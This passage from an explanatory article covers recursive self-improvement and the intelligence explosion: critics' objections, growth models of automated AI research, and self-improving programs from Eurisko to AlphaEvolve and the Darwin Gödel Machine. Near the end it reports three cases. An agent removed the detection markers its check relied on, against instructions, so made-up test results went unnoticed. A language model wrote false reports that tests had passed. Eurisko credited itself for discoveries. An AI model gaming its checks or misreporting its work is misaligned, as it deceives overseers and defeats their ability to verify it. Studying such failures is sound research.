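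People might also choose not to start the process even if they could. Chalmers thinks this kind of obstacle is the most likely, either because people prevent the research or because the machines see no advantage in creating successors. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, though it could still improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Vinge thought preventing the research was hopeless, because any country or company that gave it up would lose the advantage to another.

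### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kelly's most radical objection is that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each with its own strengths, and compares this to the Cambrian explosion rather than to a nuclear explosion. If he is right, the claim that machines will surpass people is too unclear to be true or false.

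*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers with an example from baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major league center fielder is better at the job than the author because they are all better at each skill. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better in every respect. A reader commented that people know which skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence.

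Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to remain better than people at some tasks and worse at others. They agree with Kelly that any single score that combines many abilities is arbitrary.

But Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think this makes AI less impressive. A system can make mistakes that no person would make and still have outstanding general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack intelligence. On this view, a machine's failure at some simple task is no evidence that it would be bad at designing other machines.

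Chalmers had already restated the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. His version requires one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at programming, and some connection between that ability and others that people care about. If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, the loop can run even if the machines are very bad at judging character. This version withstands Kelly's objection, but its conclusion is weaker, because an explosion in programming ability might leave many other abilities unchanged.

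The choice of scale still matters for claims about speed. A program that becomes 10 per cent better in each generation improves exponentially on one scale, but on a logarithmic scale it gains the same amount each time. Chalmers accepts that the argument succeeds on some scales and fails on others, and asks only for a scale that fits people's ordinary judgements about intelligence. Those judgements are rather vague for anything more capable than a person.

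### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain is only part of what enables people to solve problems. A child who grew up without human company would have a normal brain but few of a modern adult's abilities. Most human ability, he wrote, comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach their limits.

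Chollet's argument is a good one against a machine that thinks in isolation, but it is weaker against AI systems that train on human writing and use the same software as people. Brains also matter more than his argument suggests. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees at home alongside children, and the chimpanzees never learned to talk.

Chollet's better argument is that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces instruments, computers and methods that help scientists make further discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but Chollet thinks that important discoveries have arrived at a roughly steady rate. He thinks this is because the easy discoveries come first, new researchers need ever longer training, and people in a large field find it harder to keep up with one another. He accepts that improvement will continue but denies that it will explode.

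Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is the natural reply, since science has never improved the brains of scientists. Machines would also remove some of the obstacles on Chollet's list. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly by the writer Michael Anissimov, quotes an earlier paper on the advantages of digital minds. One advantage is that a skill has to be learned only once. If one program becomes 10 per cent better at a job, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it. Copying removes most of the training time, but it doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

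The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on that difficulty in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites the finding by Bloom and his colleagues that sustaining Moore's law took more and more researchers. He also expects bottlenecks, because a process with many parts can't go much faster than its slowest part. Suppose a research project consists of ten month-long tasks, done one after another. If machines do nine of them instantly, the project still takes a month, and getting better at those nine tasks won't shorten it further.

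Thorstad's other evidence concerns hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. But researchers have found that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors doubled about 25 times, so on this pattern performance would have improved by about 25 equal steps.

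These figures show that intelligence is not the same as computing power, but the proportionality thesis is a separate claim, that more intelligent systems are better designers whatever hardware they run on. Equal steps can also come faster and faster, like Kurzweil's levels, if more capable machines bring about the doublings sooner. Thorstad's stronger claim is that this won't happen, because discoveries get harder faster than machines get better at making them. Economists have tried to measure which effect is larger, and their estimates vary by field. Thorstad argues against rapid and sustained growth, but the argument allows for machines slowly becoming far more capable than people.

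### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence is all that progress requires. He argues that no amount of thought about what biologists already know will reveal why cells age. Someone has to do experiments and wait for the cells to change. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can help researchers choose what to test, but people must check them against real-world processes, which can't be sped up.

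Anissimov answers in *Think Twice* that a lack of ideas has often been the obstacle. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. He also lists ways to speed up experiments, such as making them smaller, running many at once and choosing the most informative ones. One laboratory robot already tests 1,536 compounds at a time.

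His historical examples are cases where the missing idea looks obvious in hindsight, and he doesn't count the problems where people had good ideas but lacked data. Running more experiments at once also can't shorten the longest one, which makes Kelly's objection strong for medicine. A drug company that wants to know whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives can test a thousand treatments together, but it still has to wait for the results.

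For recursive self-improvement, the need for experiments matters most in research on AI itself. Kelly says that inventing new kinds of mind also takes data and trial and error. This is plainly true in machine learning, because researchers find out whether an idea works by training a model and testing it. These experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for living cells, but they compete for computing power, and large ones take months.

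Suppose each generation in the calculation about speed also needs six months of building and testing that thought can't shorten, on top of the thinking time that halves. The waits are then 2½ years, 1½ years, one year and nine months, and they keep falling towards six months. Growth becomes exponential, with speed doubling about every six months, and there is no longer a date at which speed becomes infinite. Speed would still increase about a thousandfold every five years. Thinkism is thus an objection to an instant explosion, but does little to rule out very fast progress.

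Kelly accepts much of this. In a 2008 post that *Think Twice* quotes, he wrote that nothing seems to prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves, and probably, though less surely, a smarter one. That is more than he had allowed two years earlier, when he suggested that people might have Type 1 minds. By 2017, he expected AI to speed up scientific discovery significantly. He called an AI singularity highly unlikely but not impossible, and compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth preparing for but shouldn't determine policy on everything else. He added that he could be wrong, since someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence or find that intelligence has no limit.

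He was confident in 2017 partly because he had asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. They told him they had no way to measure it, and that progress didn't look exponential anyway. Researchers still have no measure of intelligence as a whole, but they have since found exponential growth in one stand-in for it, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish.

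## Growth models of automated AI research

Economists have used a single equation to find out whether machines improve faster than discoveries get harder. In most of this work, they assume that the number of chips stays fixed and ask whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. New chip factories take years to build, while researchers can run a better program almost at once.

### From research labour to software

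The equation comes from Charles Jones, the economist whose more general version of it Kremer discussed. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1 − β takes the place of φ in the version Kremer discussed.

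With a fixed team of people, the percentage growth rate falls whenever β is above 0. This changes if AI does the research. Let A measure how efficiently the software runs, and let C be the fixed supply of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

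Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, exponential if p is 1, and singular (infinite in finite time) if p is above 1. The threshold p = 1 is the same as r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, so growth is singular when λ is greater than β.

In a field where software improves at a steady percentage rate, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is 2, doubling the labour doubles the software twice, and once AI does the research, this quadruples the labour. If r is 0.5, doubling the labour improves the software by only 41 per cent, which then adds 41 per cent more labour, and the next gain is smaller.

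| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.81 times as long |

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on p. The last two rows have the same r, but if the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after 7.7 years in one case and 5.3 years in the other.

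Notation differs between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent called p here, so the third row of the table would have an r of 1.2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the older φ and writes the same threshold as φ + λ > 1.

### Estimates of r

The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They applied Jones's equation to past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward) and language models. They measured software quality by training efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard falls. They measured labour by the number of different people who had published papers in the field.

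*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites estimates of r for three fields, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third lies wholly above 1.

Chan and colleagues used such values to calculate how quickly software would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

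A λ of 1.40 is odd, however. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's λ can't exceed 1 because extra researchers get in one another's way. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 puts r just below 1, and the acceleration disappears. But this test is probably too harsh, because both numbers come from the same data, and such data determine their ratio more precisely than either number alone. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.4, the pace still rises tenfold in just under two years.

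Automation would still matter if r were below 1, because the labour supply would jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if systems as good as experts needed no more computing power to run than today's. AI companies now employ thousands. If labour rose a thousandfold, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, progress would at first be 32 times as fast. It would then slow down, but the software would be a thousand times better by the time its percentage growth rate fell back to its old level.

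There are several reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates:

- Ho and Whitfill measured training efficiency, but the number of researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how efficiently finished systems run. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.
- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the credit given to software may belong to it. The transformer brings large gains in big training runs and small ones in little runs. With a fixed supply of chips, r would then be lower than the past suggests.
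- The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would raise r.
- A count of authors can miss people in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed nothing, so it could push r either way.

The second point may be the most damaging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if companies stopped adding chips, AI capabilities would stop improving however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for other kinds.

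### Whether computing power would hold research back

The equation so far contains only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Whitfill and Wu added it as a second input. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the threshold for r does not change. If σ is below 1, extra researchers without more computing power eventually add almost nothing. Growth then accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

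Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the companies bought more of it per employee. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to wages raises the ratio of computing power to staff by 2 per cent. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58. If σ is that high, a lack of computing power would not prevent an explosion.

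They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. A unit of computing power became cheaper over the decade, but experiments of that size became more expensive because the models grew so much. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

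Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and the data are poor for both. They had one press report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this means assuming the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They say this estimate could be badly wrong.

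More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But it doesn't allow more experiments if they have to keep pace with the largest models, because the same improvement makes the next large model more powerful too. How much better software helps therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but Chan and colleagues point out that results from these models may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

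Even a real bottleneck could leave room for a great deal of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That limit rules out infinite growth but would still allow about 30 years of progress in one year.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

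The standard model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

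Neither efficiency nor capability is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, as in Thorstad's argument. Using Tadepalli's figure for how far one task can make up for another, an AI system that can do half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however efficient it is, and one that can do 90 per cent can raise it up to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power must cover more and more tasks, so research output never reaches those limits.

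Each part has its own r, and growth accelerates without limit only if both are above 1. Tadepalli used earlier studies to estimate r for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he estimated it at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of task that the systems complete half the time. When he drew every input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases.

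The model leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need, so that percentage is less informative than it sounds. A more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker part in 80 per cent of cases. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases where efficiency improved slowest, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

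### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues, economists at METR and several universities, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI to keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. They trace one cycle of this feedback, in which more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if a doubling of research effort leads, by the end of the cycle, to more than another doubling.

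They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For the first part of the loop, they assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. (This ratio is λ/β again, except that effort now includes computing power as well as labour.) Each doubling of training computing power has coincided with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

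The last part of the loop is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, but the condition requires 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think 9 per cent is too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and research needs more than engineers' labour.

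They conclude that the feedback is too weak at present but probably getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also less certain than the result suggests. One estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else, the loop needs only about 7 per cent a point, so 9 would be enough.

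Progress could also accelerate, but only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It may help less with designing new kinds of model, where checking an idea takes a lot of resources.

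For the same reason, AI might become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. The loop would then run with little effect on the rest of the economy. But holding the number of chips fixed leaves out a second loop, in which more capable AI earns more money and companies spend it on more chips and data. That loop is slower, but it could keep progress accelerating where software alone would not.

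### The time each round takes

In all these equations, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company must first design, train and deploy a new system, and Chan and colleagues report that training alone can take three months or more. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

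Under the equation dA/dt = A², starting from 1, A becomes infinite after one year if improvement is continuous. If the gains instead arrive once a year, so that each year A increases by its own square, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows very quickly but is finite every year, whatever rule sets the size of the steps, because a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity.

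Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A do not.

The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is 2 years. The second condition is much easier to meet, because gains can get smaller each time as long as their total has no ceiling.

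Ord traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 model has each doubling take half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's later example. The table compares Solomonoff's model with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
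| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two columns are the same until the fourth doubling. After that, the computers in the right-hand column become 16 times as fast every year, which is exponential growth with no singularity.

Moravec worked out how quickly the machines must speed up for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the total wait grows without limit. With a first wait of two years, a million generations would take about 29 years. If the speeds instead rise as the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. The required growth in speed is just above the first case, so exponential growth is more than enough. But in Moravec's model, as in Solomonoff's, improvements never get harder to find and building a new chip has no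 minimum time.

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. With Ord's steps, growth is normally super-exponential without leading to one, so a shrinking doubling time does not prove that a singularity is approaching. In the example with yearly steps, A doubles once in the first year and nearly eleven times in the fifth. Its doubling time falls from a year to about five weeks, but the generation time stays the same.

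The generation time could also limit the pace of progress forecast by Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would need software about a hundred times better than the last. Companies could avoid some of this wait by improving a model after its main training run, or by reducing the compute it needs to run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms could also keep shortening training runs and experiments. Ord accepts that these times could fall greatly, but thinks they are very unlikely to approach zero.

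Some loops can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the program that gives it instructions and tools. But that program is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Other loops take months, such as designing a better training run, or decades, such as developing a new way to print chips.

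He thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. The ceiling might come from the chips, the training data or the type of algorithm, and could be far below the highest intelligence possible in principle.

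This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. If discoveries get harder, the fast exponential phase could be slower or never occur. Automation could also matter without changing the shape of growth. If it only made everything happen ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Chess ratings show how the choice of scale can make the same growth look linear or exponential. A player's rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If chess programs gain the same number of points each year, their ratings grow linearly while those odds grow exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess.

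A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too. But Ord points out that the singularity disappears on a scale that has a maximum. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right completes about 100 tasks for every mistake, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right completes about 1,000. If its accuracy reaches 100 per cent on a certain date, the number of tasks per mistake becomes infinite on that date, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes.

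No amount of data from a limited period can show whether a singularity will occur either. That depends on the whole future of the process, including how far the generation time can fall. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but there would be no singularity if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report the generation time.

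The same caution applies to METR's measurements of task length. A system that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite score, but it would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. The score also measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how quickly the system completes it, so even an infinite score would not by itself shorten the generation time.

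## Programs that improve programs

A program is text, so a program can edit other programs and even itself. Researchers have tried to build software that improves in this way since the 1970s. Early attempts made quick gains and then stalled. Newer systems use a language model to propose changes, and some of the results now run in Google's data centres.

### Eurisko

In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code and used about 250 rules of thumb to alter concepts and pick out the interesting results. Starting from simple ideas about sets, it arrived at prime numbers and at the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing good ideas. Lenat thought this was because its rules never changed, and rules that suited sets worked poorly for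 numbers.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored its rules in the same form as its concepts, so rules could alter other rules. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space war game Traveller. The fleet won, and another won the next year after the tournament's rules changed. Lenat had gone through Eurisko's ideas each morning to throw out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. One of the rules Eurisko produced earned almost the highest possible rating before he found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever an idea turned out well.

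Eurisko stalled too. Lenat's explanation was that a small change to a very short program often gives another meaningful program, but as programs get longer, nearly every change gives nonsense. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers drew a broader lesson from such failures and came to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

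Hall accepted that every such program so far had stalled, but doubted that every possible one must. Evolution also searches among small changes, he argued, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. This is a fair reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it gives less reason to expect fast improvement, because life consisted of single cells for most of its history.

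### From proof to testing

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that contains an exact description of its own code, its computer and its goal. The program searches for proofs about itself, and it rewrites its code only when it has proved that switching to the new version now will serve the goal better than continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

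A proof that a change will improve a program is almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes software with the help of a language model. A new tool for running tests might help the program or confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task. Nobody can write all of that down as axioms, so the practical test is to add the tool and count how many tasks the program then completes.

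Testing is practical because it doesn't require a guarantee that a change is an improvement. A change can pass by luck, or because it helps only with the tasks tested. Natural selection has the same weakness.

### One round of search with a language model

The other thing missing from Eurisko was a good source of changes. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of human code can suggest changes to long programs that still make sense. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models for this. It works as follows:

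1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that gives any version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a stored program to improve, and puts it in a prompt with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model replies with passages to replace and new passages to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
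5. It stores promising programs with their scores and goes back to step 2.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains a neural network to recognize images. The current version gets 86.2 per cent of them right. The language model writes that the network has only three blocks of layers, adds three more, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. The AlphaEvolve system would then train the new network to see whether it does better.

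AlphaEvolve uses variation, selection and inheritance, but its variation is far less random than Avida's. It needs thousands of suggestions and can evolve hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used small language models, needed millions and could evolve 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues always showed the model the original program instead of the best ones so far, and also when they used only a small model, so selection and good suggestions both contributed to the gains.

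### What AlphaEvolve achieved

The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 grids that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 grids with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, for grids that may contain complex numbers. It made a series of 15 changes to improve a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the new one.

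Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work as building blocks for larger grids, which is where the savings matter. As a building block, the new method saves about 2 per cent each time it is applied. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other grid sizes.

Novikov and colleagues then tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Most of the published improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to present them to the system.

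The savings at Google are better evidence of practical value, because Google measured them on working systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power |
| How Gemini's training divides up large matrix multiplications | That step runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
| Low-level code for a central step in transformers | That step runs 32% faster |
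| A circuit in one of Google's AI chips | Removes unnecessary bits, though other design software found the same saving |

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the job-assignment rule had been in use for over a year before the announcement. Novikov and colleagues report that work on the matrix multiplications took days, where it used to take engineers months.

The second row describes a small case of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini models shortened the training of Gemini models. It also shows a bottleneck. If making a step 23 per cent faster cuts training time by only 1 per cent, that step takes up about 5 per cent of training, so even reducing its time to zero would save no more than that.

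*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Matching one year of that progress would take about 110 improvements of 1 per cent, so AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini's training was worth a few days of progress.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

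AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, improves the program that makes the improvements. It started with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. This agent had only two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, as are those with few descendants. An agent's chance is proportional to

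1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is how many working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20 per cent. Once it has produced nine working agents, its chance is about the same as that of a weaker agent with none. The weaker ones stay in the archive because a change that looks useless now may become useful later.

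Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the results with those of versions that lacked one part of the design.

| Version | SWE-bench (% solved) | Polyglot (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
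| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

These figures come from samples of up to 200 tasks. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

In the fourth row, the starting agent made all the changes, so later agents got better at programming tasks but could not use that skill to improve the next agent. Without this feedback, scores on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Roughly a third of the gain therefore seems to come from self-improvement, and the rest from ordinary search. Another sign of feedback is that 51 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made all the changes.

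The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the two cheaper versions cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent.

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agents learned to replace a single passage in a file, to try again if an attempt had changed only the tests, and to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. Human engineers had built similar features into other agents, and the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine thus caught up with human designers in about two weeks but didn't pass them. The paper leaves open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

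### Gaming the score

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a made-up report that it had run tests and they had all passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could score up to 2 points.

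One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting made-up results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers the check relied on, against instructions, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such tricks were more common when the code was visible.

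Eurisko's self-crediting rule exploited the same kind of weakness forty years earlier. Selection keeps whatever scores well, so neither program needed to intend to cheat. In this case the researchers noticed because they read the code, which gets harder as programs grow longer and change more often.

### Successors

Several later systems change parts of the design that Zhang and colleagues had fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. This makes sense because a line that wins in the end can fall behind on the way, as some of Lenski's bacteria did. The best agent in the SWE-bench run, for example, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Live-SWE-agent instead rewrites its tools while working on a task.

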